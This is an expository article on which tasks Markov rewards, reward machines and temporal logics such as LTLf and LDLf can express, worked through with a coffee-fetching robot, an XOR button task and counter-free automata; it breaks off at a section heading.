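# What Temporal Logics, Reward Machines and Markov Rewards Can Express

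## Tasks, traces and what it means to express an objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward, a number it receives after each step. Somebody has to choose those numbers, usually by defining a Markov reward, which fixes one number for each transition (a state, an action and the state that follows). Researchers also specify tasks in two other ways. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that tracks what has happened so far and assigns rewards accordingly. A temporal logic is a language of formulas about whole histories, such as "always avoid the stairs and eventually reach the dock".

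If a reward could express every task, it would matter little which tasks each language can state. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed roughly this in his reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out the conditions on preferences under which the hypothesis holds, without confirming or refuting it. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* argues that it fails for Markov rewards, using risk-averse and other natural tasks as counterexamples.

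### The environment and the robot

An environment is a Markov decision process (MDP) without a reward. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state, and, for every state s and action a, the probability P(s, a, s′) that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses an office laid out as a grid, where a robot must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decoration. A smaller floor plan is enough here, with a hall whose three doors lead to a coffee room, an office and an alcove containing a decoration. The robot starts in the hall. From there it can enter any of the three rooms, and from a room it can only return to the hall. Every move succeeds, and the run never ends. The state is only the robot's position, so there are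 four states.

A labelling function attaches a label to each transition: the set of propositions (named facts) that are true at that step. The robot's world has three of them:

- c: the robot has coffee, which it gets on entering the coffee room
- o: the robot is at the office
- d: the robot has knocked over the decoration, which happens whenever it enters the alcove

Each is true only on the step when the event happens. For example, c is false again once the robot is back in the hall with the cup, because the label depends on a single transition and the robot's position does not show whether it has the cup. The sequence of labels from one run is its trace. A robot that gets coffee, returns to the hall and enters the office produces the trace {c}, ∅, {o}, where ∅ is the empty label.

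The task is: fetch coffee, then reach the office, never d. An empty-handed visit to the office along the way does no harm.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action. It is stationary if these probabilities depend only on the current state, and history-dependent if they may depend on everything that has happened so far. In the hall, a stationary policy without randomness picks the same door every time, so it can never complete the task. A history-dependent policy can complete it easily. A stationary policy that flips a coin in the hall to choose between the coffee room and the office also works, though less directly, because with probability 1 the robot eventually gets coffee and afterwards reaches the office.

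Most of the field combines a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … into one value using the discounted return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is its expected return, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. Total and average rewards are alternatives with different limits.

### The task as a Markov reward

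A Markov reward can't give the robot 1 only for bringing coffee into the office here, because the last move of a delivery, from hall to office, is the same move a robot without coffee makes. Both must get the same reward. If that reward is 1, the robot can collect it forever by going back and forth between hall and office without visiting the coffee room, and if it is 0, the robot gets no reward for a delivery.

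Whatever rewards the designer puts on the transitions, at least one optimal policy will never deliver coffee. By a textbook theorem, a finite environment with discounted returns always has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, and on this floor plan such a policy uses the same door forever.

The problem is that the state does not record whether the robot is carrying coffee. If one bit is added for this, a Markov reward of 1 for entering the office with a cup is sufficient. Results about what Markov rewards can express therefore always depend on the choice of state. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) gives the same reason for moving beyond plain rewards, namely that a function of states and actions alone cannot capture a task that depends on history, such as visiting several targets in a set order.

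### The task as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, builds formulas from propositions, the Boolean connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "implies") and a few operators about time. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, sets out the standard reading on infinite traces. A formula is true or false at each position i of a trace, counting from 0:

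- A proposition p is true at i if p is in the label at i.
- X φ ("next") is true at i if φ is true at i + 1.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true at i if ψ is true at some position k ≥ i, and φ is true at every position from i up to but not including k.
- F φ ("eventually") is true at i if φ is true at i or at some later position. It abbreviates "true U φ".
- G φ ("always") is true at i if φ is true at i and at every later position. It abbreviates ¬F¬φ.

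A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. The robot's task becomes

F(c ∧ X F o) ∧ G ¬d

or in words: at some step the robot gets coffee and at a later step it is at the office, and at no step does it knock over the decoration. "Until" gives a stricter variant. Adding (¬o) U c rules out any visit to the office before the first coffee, so the trace {o}, ∅, {c}, ∅, {o} satisfies the original formula and violates the stricter one.

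A formula is either true or false of a given trace. A policy produces traces at random, so its value under a formula is the probability that it produces a trace satisfying the formula.

Many tasks end, and for those it is more natural to read the same formulas on finite traces. In 2013 De Giacomo and Vardi studied this reading, under the name LTLf, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. The syntax is unchanged, but every position mentioned in the truth conditions must exist, so X φ is false at the last step whatever φ is. For example, a delivery agent in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) has the rule G(low → X charge), meaning that whenever the battery is low, the next step is charging. If the battery is low on the last step, the agent has broken the rule, since there is no next step on which to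 charge. A designer who finds that too harsh can use a second operator, weak next, which is true at the end of a trace. *LeanLTL* (2025), a formalisation of these logics for the proof assistant Lean, defines both operators.

Other formulas change their meaning more drastically. On an infinite trace, G F o means that the robot is at the office infinitely often. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace it means only that the robot is at the office at the last step. If o holds at the last step, then every step has an o at or after it. If o does not hold there, the formula fails because the last step has no o at or after it. F G o, "from some point on, always at the office", reduces to the same condition. The coffee formula keeps its meaning on finite traces, except that "never d" covers only the steps up to the end.

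### The task as a machine

A finite automaton has a finite set of states U, a start state u₀, a set of accepting states, and an update function that maps the current state and a label to the next state. It reads a finite trace one label at a time and accepts the trace if it ends in an accepting state. Four states are enough for the coffee task. A label containing d leads to u₃ from any state. For labels without d, the update is as follows.

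| State | Situation | Next state when d is false |
|---|---|---|
| u₀ (start) | no coffee yet | u₁ if c is true, otherwise u₀ |
| u₁ | coffee fetched | u₂ if o is true, otherwise u₁ |
| u₂ (accepting) | coffee delivered | u₂ |
| u₃ | decoration knocked over | u₃ |

This automaton accepts exactly the finite traces that satisfy the formula.

A reward machine is an automaton that outputs rewards instead of having accepting states. It is a tuple (U, u₀, δᵤ, δᵣ) of machine states, a start state, an update function and a reward-output function. Toro Icarte and colleagues define two versions. In the general version, δᵣ assigns each machine state a Markov reward function, which applies while the machine is in that state. In the simple version, δᵣ takes the machine state and the current label and returns a number. A general machine with a single state is a Markov reward, so reward machines can express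 everything Markov rewards can.

The robot's reward machine uses the four states and the update from the table, with δᵣ equal to 1 on every step that ends in u₂ and 0 on every other step. The reward machine for the coffee task in Toro Icarte and colleagues' paper instead gives a reward of 1 once, on delivery, and then the episode ends. When the run never ends, a robot rewarded only once could deliver the coffee and then wreck the decoration without losing any reward. Rewarding every step that ends in u₂ means that entering the alcove cuts off all future reward.

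A robot that goes straight for coffee and then to the office delivers the coffee on the third move. With γ = 0.9, its return is 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 8.1 if it never touches the decoration. A robot that first goes to the office without coffee delivers on the fifth move, and under the same conditions its return is 6.561.

These rewards are non-Markovian if the state is only the robot's position, because the move from hall to office sometimes earns a reward and sometimes does not. They become Markovian if the agent treats the pair (position, machine state) as its state, so ordinary learning algorithms then apply. There are at most 4 × 4 = 16 such pairs. Shao describes the formula as declarative, since it specifies what should happen, and the machine as procedural, since it specifies how to reward the agent.

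### Three yardsticks for "can express"

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. They separate the question of what task Alice has in mind from the question of which signal would get Bob to pursue it. Whether the signal "expresses" the task depends on how much of Alice's intention it has to reproduce. The literature uses three standards for this, which give different answers even for the coffee robot.

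The standard way to compare logics with automata is by the sets of traces they accept. Two specifications are equivalent if the same traces satisfy them, as with the coffee formula and the four-state automaton. One language is more expressive than another if it can define more sets of traces, and De Giacomo and Vardi use this criterion to place LTLf strictly below finite automata. This comparison does not involve an environment, probabilities or a policy. A reward does not accept or reject traces, so the comparison applies to rewards only after someone adds a rule for sorting traces into good and bad, such as a cut-off on the return.

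Results on translating formulas into rewards mostly concern optimal policies. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, call a translation optimality-preserving if every policy that is optimal for the new objective is also optimal for the old one, though the reverse need not hold. The reward machine meets this standard on the hall floor plan, because only policies that deliver on the third move and never enter the alcove reach the optimal value of 8.1, and all of them satisfy the formula with probability 1. The slower robot also satisfies the formula with probability 1 but is not optimal for the machine, which the definition allows. No Markov reward on the four positions meets the standard, by the argument about doors. Alur and colleagues require more than success on one floor plan. A learning agent does not know the transition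 probabilities, so the same translation must work for all of them, and under discounting no translation does this even for "eventually reach the goal".

The full policy ordering is the strictest of the three. An objective ranks all policies from better to worse, with ties, and a second objective expresses it only if it produces the same ranking. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, use this measure to compare 17 ways of stating objectives. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking the other can. They compare full rankings because training often stops short of an optimal policy, and then the ranking of the imperfect ones determines what the agent ends up doing. Abel and colleagues, whose impossibility results cover both policy orderings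 and sets of acceptable policies, give a related example of a grid world with a goal and a fire, where naming the best policy doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still.

The reward machine fails this test, as does every other machine with discounted rewards. Subramani and colleagues rank only stationary policies, such as those that, each time the robot is in the hall, send it to the coffee room with probability p and to the office otherwise. The formula's value is 1 for every p strictly between 0 and 1. It is 0 at p = 0, where the robot never gets coffee, and at p = 1, where it never visits the office. A discounted return can't change this abruptly, because steps far in the future contribute little to it, so a small change in p makes only a small change in the return. A return that ranks all the intermediate policies as equal must therefore rank the policies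 at p = 0 and p = 1 as equal to them.

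## Which tasks a Markov reward can express

With discounted returns, a Markov reward can rank policies only in a restricted way, because of how a policy earns its value. The occupancy measure ρ of a policy has one entry per transition, the discounted expected number of times the policy makes that transition:

ρ(s, a, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ × Pr(step t goes from s to s′ by action a)

A transition earns the same reward R(s, a, s′) every time, so the policy's value is

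V = Σ R(s, a, s′) × ρ(s, a, s′)

summed over all transitions. This is the inner product of the reward table and the occupancy measure. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, base several of their impossibility proofs on the same split. The designer chooses R, while the environment and the policy fix ρ, so the designer can't set the value of each policy separately. If one policy's occupancy measure lies halfway between those of two others, its value lies halfway between theirs under every reward.

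### The XOR task

A small example shows how much this rules out. A robot starts in the left or the right room, with probability ½ each, and stays there. At every step it presses button A or button B. The policy AB presses A in the left room and B in the right one, and AA, BA and BB are named the same way. The task, XOR (for "exclusive or"), is to use different buttons in the two rooms, so AB and BA are acceptable and AA and BB are not. The random start needs no new definition because, as Abel and colleagues point out, one can add a start state from which every action leads to the rooms with the desired probabilities.

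With γ = 0.9, the discounted number of button presses in a run is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Half of all runs take place in each room, so the occupancy measures are:

| Policy | Left, A | Left, B | Right, A | Right, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| AB | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| BA | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The rows for AB and BA add up to 5 in every column, and so do the rows for AA and BB. Value is linear in these numbers, so every reward table satisfies

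V(AB) + V(BA) = V(AA) + V(BB).

If AB and BA were both worth more than AA and BB, the left side of the equation would be larger than the right, so no Markov reward can express the task. Changing the discount factor only replaces the fives with another number. A nonlinear function of V, which Subramani and colleagues include in their comparison, need not satisfy the equation.

### Optimal policies and per-state choices

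Skalse and Abate characterise exactly which sets of policies can be the optimal policies for a Markov reward, where "optimal" means optimal from every state. A set qualifies if and only if each state can be assigned a non-empty list of allowed actions such that the set contains exactly the policies that use only allowed actions. Given such lists, a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others makes exactly those policies optimal. Conversely, under any Markov reward, the value of taking an action in a state and acting optimally afterwards is the same for all optimal policies, so whether an action is optimal in one state can't depend on what the policy does in another.

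XOR fails this test. If AB and BA are both optimal, both buttons must be allowed in both rooms, so AA and BB are optimal too. Abel and colleagues give a more natural example, "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the robot's cell. For the four constant policies to be optimal, every direction must be allowed in every cell, so a robot that moves at random is optimal too. A Markov reward also cannot make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would do equally well.

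A single deterministic stationary policy always passes the test. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) assigns a reward of +1 when the agent takes the policy's action and −1 when it doesn't. A task with two acceptable policies can fail. With four states and three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies and 3,240 pairs of them, but only the 324 pairs that differ in a single state pass.

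### Three kinds of task

Abel and colleagues consider more than optimal policies, and let Alice, their imagined designer, state a task in any of three forms. They compare policies by their value from the start state and consider only deterministic stationary policies.

- A set of acceptable policies. The reward must make all of them optimal and every other policy worse. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable one.
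- A policy order, which is a partial ranking of policies. The values must agree with every comparison in it.
- A trajectory order, which is a partial ranking of runs of some fixed length. The discounted returns of the runs must agree with it.

The looser version can express some tasks that the strict version cannot. Suppose every policy in the two rooms is acceptable except BB. A reward of 1 for pressing A and 0 for pressing B gives AA a value of 10, AB and BA 5 each, and BB 0. The strict version requires AA, AB and BA to have equal values, but the equation above would then give BB the same value.

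Their main impossibility result, Theorem 4.1, is that for each of the three forms there is some environment and some task that no Markov reward expresses. XOR is an example for all three. In the trajectory case, the robot passes through the left room and then the right one, pressing one button in each, and the same cancellation occurs in the returns. They also note that changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities between the two states does not make XOR expressible. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) informally restate the theorem as holding in every finite environment. This is too strong, because in an environment with only one state, a reward can make any non-empty set of actions optimal.

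Another of their counterexamples is less troubling. Its task prescribes an action in a state the agent never reaches, and no reward can separate two policies that differ only in that state. Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks from the start because the two policies produce the same histories.

### Finding a reward by linear programming

Because values are linear in the reward table, a computer can search for a suitable table efficiently. For a set of acceptable policies with equal values, Abel and colleagues proceed as follows:

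1. List the fringe, meaning the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
2. Compute the occupancy measure of every acceptable policy and every fringe policy.
3. Treat the rewards as unknowns, together with a margin ε. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value, and each fringe policy to be worth at least ε less.
4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. (The rewards need fixed bounds, since otherwise scaling them up would increase ε without limit.)
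5. If ε is positive, return the rewards. If not, no Markov reward expresses the task.

The program stays small because the only unacceptable policies it considers are those on the fringe. With ten states and four actions there are over a million deterministic policies, but each acceptable policy has only 30 neighbours. The program can ignore the rest because any policy can be made optimal by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever losing value. Optimal policies must be acceptable, since a path from an acceptable policy to an unacceptable one would lose value when it stepped onto the fringe. A path from an unacceptable policy to an optimal one therefore passes through a fringe policy before entering the acceptable set. So the unacceptable policy is worth no more than that fringe policy, which is worth less than the acceptable ones.

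For XOR, the fringe consists of AA and BB. If AB and BA both have the value v, then V(AA) + V(BB) = 2v, so AA or BB must have a value of at least v, and ε can't be positive.

Policy orders need one constraint per comparison. Trajectory orders do too, but their constraints use the discounted steps of each run instead of the occupancy measure. In all three cases, the running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and the task description.

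This efficiency depends on letting rewards be any number. If every reward must be 0 or 1, deciding whether some reward agrees with a list of policy comparisons is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. Abel and colleagues show this by encoding logic puzzles. Each variable and each negation gets its own final state, with reward 1 standing for "true". For "x or y or z", an action leads to the three corresponding states with equal probability, and the task ranks this action above one that always earns 0, so at least one of the three must be true.

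### One reward for several environments

A reward that works in one environment may fail in another, even if the task is expressible in both. In the example behind Theorem 4.7, Abel and colleagues use two environments with the same states and actions. The agent starts by moving at random to state 1 or state 2, and the task is to take action a in state 1 and action b in state 2. In one environment, a means "stay" and b means "switch", so the agent should end up in state 1. In the other, the effects are reversed, so the agent should end up in state 2. A reward that depends only on the state can favour only one of the two states, so it fails in at least one of the environments.

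That example applies only to rewards that ignore actions, because a reward of 1 for the right action in each state works in both environments. They suspected that similar cases exist for rewards that do take actions into account. The two rooms provide such a case for policy orders. Suppose AA is best, AB and BA are tied, and BB is worst. If the robot starts in each room with probability ½, the tie requires A's advantage over B to be equal in the two rooms. If it starts on the left with probability ⅔, the advantage must be twice as large on the right. Each environment has a suitable reward, but no reward suits both, because only an advantage of zero meets both conditions, and then AA no longer beats AB.

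Alice can put the constraints for all the possible environments into one linear program if she knows which environments those are. Otherwise, she may choose a reward that fits none of the environments her agent will face.

### How common are inexpressible tasks?

Abel and colleagues also tested random tasks. For each data point, they drew 200 sets of acceptable policies and ran the linear program on each set. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, random transition probabilities and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set contained two policies. They then varied one feature at a time.

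In nearly every setting, some tasks could not be expressed by any reward. More tasks were expressible under the looser version, in which acceptable policies may differ in value. The expressible share fell as the sets grew and, most strikingly, as the policies within a set became less alike. The list of allowed actions explains this pattern, since policies that differ in many states produce many mixtures, all of which would have to be acceptable. "On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" warns that these trends may be specific to the environments it sampled. Random sets of policies are also weak evidence of how often the tasks people actually want are inexpressible.

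### The preferences that fit a Markov reward

Bowling and colleagues ask what conditions preferences must meet for a Markov reward to express them. They start with preferences between probability distributions over finite histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. One policy counts as better than another if, from some history length onwards, its distribution over histories is always preferable.

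Four of their five axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

- Completeness: for any two distributions, one is better or they are equally good. Without this axiom, some outcomes are not comparable at all, as some philosophers hold of justice and mercy. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that accepting the reward hypothesis means excluding goals of this kind.
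- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. Giving this up allows preferences to run in a circle, which no single number can represent.
- Independence: if A is better than B, it stays better when one mixes both with the same C in the same proportion. A cap on expected cost breaks this axiom, because mixing in a cheap C can bring an option that was over the cap back under it.
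- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Someone who gives this up may refuse any risk of C, however tiny, whatever the gain.

Preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u on histories such that the preferred distribution has the higher expected utility. We can then define the reward for each transition as the amount by which it raises u, though this amount may depend on the entire history before the transition.

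To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom that they call temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the distribution A with the transition t placed in front of every history. Each transition must have a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B, these two gambles are equally good:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise A

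Setting the expected utilities equal and rearranging gives

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)).

Putting t in front of A and B may shrink the difference between their utilities, but it can't reverse that difference or create one where there was none. Let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and let r(t) be the utility of t alone. The equation becomes u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A). Applying this repeatedly to the rest of the history gives a sum of Markov rewards, each multiplied by the discount factors of the transitions before it. Conversely, any reward of this form satisfies all five axioms.

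The coffee robot's task violates the fifth axiom. Entering the office without coffee is no better than staying out, so the axiom implies that entering is no better after a trip to the coffee room, when in fact it is. XOR also violates the axiom when one run passes through both rooms, because the better choice on the right is whichever of A and B was not pressed on the left.

The theorem covers all distributions over histories, including those that no policy can produce in a given environment, so a goal may violate the axioms and still have a suitable reward on a particular floor plan. For example, if the only way to the office led through the coffee room, rewarding the robot for reaching the office would be enough.

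### Discounts that vary

The factor γ(t) may differ between transitions, whereas reinforcement learning usually fixes a single γ for all of them. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives an example that a fixed γ cannot express. An agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and it can jump down a level but not climb back up. Pitis assigns a utility to each of seven routes, including 100 and 0 to two of the routes that never change paths. With γ = 0.9, the only reward on three states that fits the other five routes gives −30 to the route worth 100 and −20 to the route worth 0, which reverses their order. The same reversal occurs for every fixed γ below 1.

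These utilities are rational by Pitis's seven axioms, which combine versions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms with conditions on planning over time. The axioms lead to a discount that depends on the state and action, and that can exceed 1 in places as long as the weight on future rewards eventually shrinks towards zero. Still, for any fixed discount γ below 1, Pitis constructs a reward with the same optimal policy and optimal values, though it may rank the other policies incorrectly.

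Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach a similar form with one extra axiom, memorylessness, which means that the past never changes which of two futures is better. Each transition then has a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. To get a plain sum of rewards, they need a stronger axiom, additivity, which forces every multiplier to be 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that memorylessness is equivalent to their own fifth axiom, given the other four axioms, if γ(t) may be larger than 1.

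### Adding memory to the state

One could object that all this only shows that the designer left too much out of the state. Adding one bit to the state fixed the coffee task. "Always move in the same direction" is just as easy to fix, because the designer can add the robot's first direction to the state and give a reward of 1 for each move that repeats it. Bowling and colleagues also point to later work that extends the state to solve the version of XOR in which one run visits both states. If the state contains the whole history, every preference that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms has a Markov reward, namely the change in utility at each step.

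But memory doesn't help with the two rooms that the robot never leaves. Each run takes place in one room, so its history doesn't show which button the robot would have pressed in the other. Even if the reward depends on the entire history, a policy's value is still the average of its expected returns in the two rooms, so the equation between the four policies still holds. The preferences violate the independence axiom, because preferring AB to AA means preferring B in the right room, while preferring BA to BB means preferring A there. Memory can fix only violations of the fifth axiom, because the other four already concern complete histories. Many goals that involve risk or several objectives therefore can't be expressed as rewards, however much the agent remembers.

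Where memory does help, Pitis builds a sufficient state by grouping histories after which the agent has the same preferences about what to do next, but a finite environment may yield infinitely many groups. Storing the whole history is impractical. On the coffee robot's floor plan, there are 59,049 possible histories after 20 moves, and the number triples with every further visit to a room. The delivery task, however, needs only the four states of its reward machine, paired with the robot's position.

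## Finite-trace tasks: star-free languages, regular languages and reward machines

As the coffee task showed, a reward that depends on history can become Markovian on pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a machine state. These pairs form a larger environment, the product. When the robot takes action a in s and arrives in s′, the machine reads the label L(s, a, s′) and updates its own state, so the transition probabilities are

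P′((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = P(s, a, s′) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The reward for this transition is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)), which depends on nothing earlier.

Suppose the coffee robot starts at (hall, u₀) and goes to the office before it has any coffee:

| Move | Robot enters | Label | Pair after the move | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | office | {o} | (office, u₀) | 0 |
| 2 | hall | ∅ | (hall, u₀) | 0 |
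| 3 | coffee room | {c} | (coffee room, u₁) | 0 |
| 4 | hall | ∅ | (hall, u₁) | 0 |
| 5 | office | {o} | (office, u₂) | 1 |
| 6 | hall | ∅ | (hall, u₂) | 1 |

Moves 1 and 5 both go from the hall to the office, but in the product they start from different pairs, so they can earn different rewards. The robot can reach only 11 of the 16 pairs. For example, it is never in the coffee room while the machine is in u₀, because entering the room moves the machine to u₁.

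With γ = 0.9, a robot at (hall, u₁) can earn 10 by entering the office at once, or 8.1 by making another trip for coffee first, so the optimal policy takes the office door. At (hall, u₀), the optimal policy takes the coffee door, because going to the office first would only delay the delivery.

### A larger class of policies

That policy is stationary and deterministic on pairs, but history-dependent on positions alone. The product therefore lets both the reward and the policy depend on the past, and the second change matters as much as the first. If the machine gave the same rewards but the robot saw only its position, its best stationary policy would be to flip a fair coin in the hall between the coffee room and the office, with a value of about 5.72 instead of 8.1.

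Toro Icarte and colleagues also use the reward machine to speed up learning. A robot that enters the office without coffee gets no reward, but their algorithm computes the reward the same move would have earned in every other machine state and trains the robot on those results too. By the time the robot first finds coffee, it has already learned something about how to reach the office.

### From formulas about the past to reward machines

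The product is older than reward machines. In 1996 Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove proposed attaching rewards to formulas of past LTL, a temporal logic with operators such as "previously" and "since" in place of "next" and "until". The agent earns a formula's reward at every step where the formula is true of the history so far. An example is "somebody asked for coffee earlier, and the robot has coffee now".

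They then translated the problem into an ordinary environment with more states. Later work kept their definition of a correct translation, which requires that each new state stand for one old state, that the transition probabilities agree, and that matching runs earn the same rewards. An optimal policy for the new environment yields an optimal policy for the old one.

Sylvie Thiébaux and colleagues later used formulas about the future instead, with a special symbol meaning "give the reward now". Gretton proved in *A More Expressive Behavioral Logic for Decision-Theoretic Planning* that neither logic can express counting modulo a number, which finite automata can do. In *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018) removed this limit by attaching rewards to formulas of LDLf, which extends LTLf with regular expressions.

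Also in 2018, Toro Icarte and his coauthors introduced reward machines, which let a designer write the automaton directly instead of deriving it from a formula. Alberto Camacho and colleagues argued in 2019 that designers could still write in whichever formal language suits them and have software translate the result into a reward machine.

### What LTLf can define

Exactly which tasks LTLf can express is a classical question with several equivalent answers. Erlich, Ledent and Ziemiański (2026), in *Algebraic Characterization of FO-definable Languages of Higher-Dimensional Automata*, list five conditions on a set of finite traces. If one of them holds, they all do (leaving aside whether the empty trace counts):

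- An LTLf formula defines the set.
- A formula of first-order logic defines it. The variables stand for positions in the trace, and the formula can compare two positions and test which label a position has.
- A star-free expression describes it. Such expressions start from single labels, the empty set and the empty trace, and combine them by union, complement and concatenation, without the star that means "repeat any number of times".
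- A counter-free automaton accepts it. In such an automaton, if reading some block of labels several times in a row leads from a state back to itself, reading the block once already does.
- A finite aperiodic monoid recognises it. A monoid is a set with an associative multiplication and an identity element. To recognise a set of traces, one assigns an element to each label and multiplies along the trace, and the product decides whether the trace belongs. "Aperiodic" means that for every element x, the powers x, x², x³, … eventually stop changing.

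Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved that star-free expressions define the same languages as finite aperiodic monoids. Robert McNaughton and Seymour Papert showed that counter-free automata and first-order logic also define these languages, and Hans Kamp connected temporal logic to first-order logic.

Removing the ban on counting gives the regular languages, which are exactly the languages LDLf can express. Straubing and Weil (2010), in *An Introduction to Finite Automata and their Connection to Logic*, credit Stephen Kleene with proving that finite automata and regular expressions describe the same sets. Boris Trakhtenbrot and Richard Büchi independently showed that monadic second-order logic, whose formulas can also quantify over sets of positions, describes these sets too.

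### An even number of presses

A simple task separates the two classes. The robot can press a switch, and p is true on every step when it does. The task is to have pressed the switch an even number of times by the end.

To see that no LTLf formula expresses this, consider only traces on which the robot presses the switch at every step. Whether a formula is true at some position of such a trace depends only on m, the number of steps left, counting the current one. For every formula, this truth value settles, meaning that it stops changing once m is large enough. The proof goes through the ways of building a formula:

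- A proposition has the same value for every m.
- If φ and ψ settle, so do ¬φ and φ ∧ ψ.
- With m steps left, X φ has the value that φ has with m − 1 steps left, so it settles one step later than φ.
- With m steps left, φ U ψ is true if ψ is true, or if φ is true and φ U ψ is true with m − 1 steps left. Take m large enough that φ and ψ have both settled. If ψ has settled on true, φ U ψ is true from then on. If both have settled on false, it is false from then on. If only φ has settled on true, φ U ψ keeps the value it had one step earlier.

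F and G are abbreviations, so they need no separate cases. Every LTLf formula is therefore either true on all sufficiently long traces of this kind or false on all of them. The task alternates forever, holding for 2, 4 and 6 presses and failing for 3, 5 and 7.

LTLf can still count up to a fixed number, as in "exactly two presses". If every episode has a time limit, a formula can list all the acceptable traces, though the formula may become enormous.

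In LDLf the task is easy to state. The new operator is ⟨ρ⟩φ, where ρ is a regular expression over time. It is true if, starting from the current step, some stretch of the trace matches ρ and φ is true right after it. In ρ, a semicolon means "followed by", a plus sign means "or", and a star means "repeated any number of times, possibly zero". A test φ? checks a formula without using up a step. The formula "end" is true when no steps are left. The task becomes

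⟨(¬p)*; (p; (¬p)*; p; (¬p)*)*⟩ end

which means that the whole trace consists of some steps without a press, followed by any number of stretches with exactly two presses each. LDLf also contains all of LTLf. X φ is ⟨true⟩φ, and φ U ψ is ⟨(φ?; true)*⟩ψ.

A reward machine needs only two states, v₀ for an even number of presses so far and v₁ for an odd number. It starts in v₀, switches state on every press and otherwise stays in the same state. The reward is 1 on each step that ends in v₀ and 0 on every other step, so the trace {p}, ∅, {p} gives rewards 0, 0, 1.

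One could also extend first-order logic with a quantifier for "the number of positions with this property is a multiple of q". Weil's *Algebraic Recognizability of Languages* reports that the extended logic still can't define every regular language, only those whose monoids contain only solvable groups. For example, suppose each label names a swap of two cups among five. The logic can't express the task of returning the cups to their original order, but an automaton can recognize when this has been done, using 120 states, one for each order of the cups.

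### Testing an automaton for counters

An expression with a star can still describe a star-free language. For example, suppose there are two labels, a and b, and exactly one of them occurs at each step. Then (ab)* is star-free, because it contains exactly the traces that do not begin with b, do not end with a and never have the same label twice in a row. The LTLf formula a ∧ G(a → X b) ∧ G(b → N a), where N is the weak next operator, describes the same set except for the empty trace. But (aa)*, the set of traces made up of an even number of a's, is not star-free, by the same proof as for the switch.

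The repetitions of a fixed block form a star-free language exactly when the block is not itself a shorter block repeated. Gretton gives traffic lights as an example of counting, since each colour stays on for a fixed number of steps. But if the labels show the colours, a light that cycles through red, red, green, green produces a star-free language by this rule.

For an arbitrary automaton, one can test for counters as follows:

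1. Minimise the automaton by removing states that no trace reaches and merging states that accept the same continuations.
2. Treat each label as a function that maps every state to the next one. Compose these functions with each other until no new ones appear. This gives the function for every possible block of labels.
3. For each function f, compute f, f², f³ and so on until a function repeats. If the sequence settles on a single function, f is harmless. If it cycles through two or more, f moves some states around in a circle, and those states form a counter.

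The language is star-free if and only if the test finds no counter. The switch automaton has a counter because a press swaps v₀ and v₁, so the powers of the press function alternate forever between swapping the states and leaving them alone. These two functions combine like 1 and 0 under addition modulo 2. The automaton for the coffee task has no counter because it never returns to a state it has left, so every sequence of powers settles.

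The first step is essential because minimising an automaton can remove a counter. For example, an automaton that switches between two accepting states at every label contains a counter, but it accepts every trace, and minimising it leaves a single state. The second step can be slow because the number of functions may grow exponentially with the number of states. Weil notes that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so nobody expects a fast method that works for every automaton.

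### The limit depends on the labels

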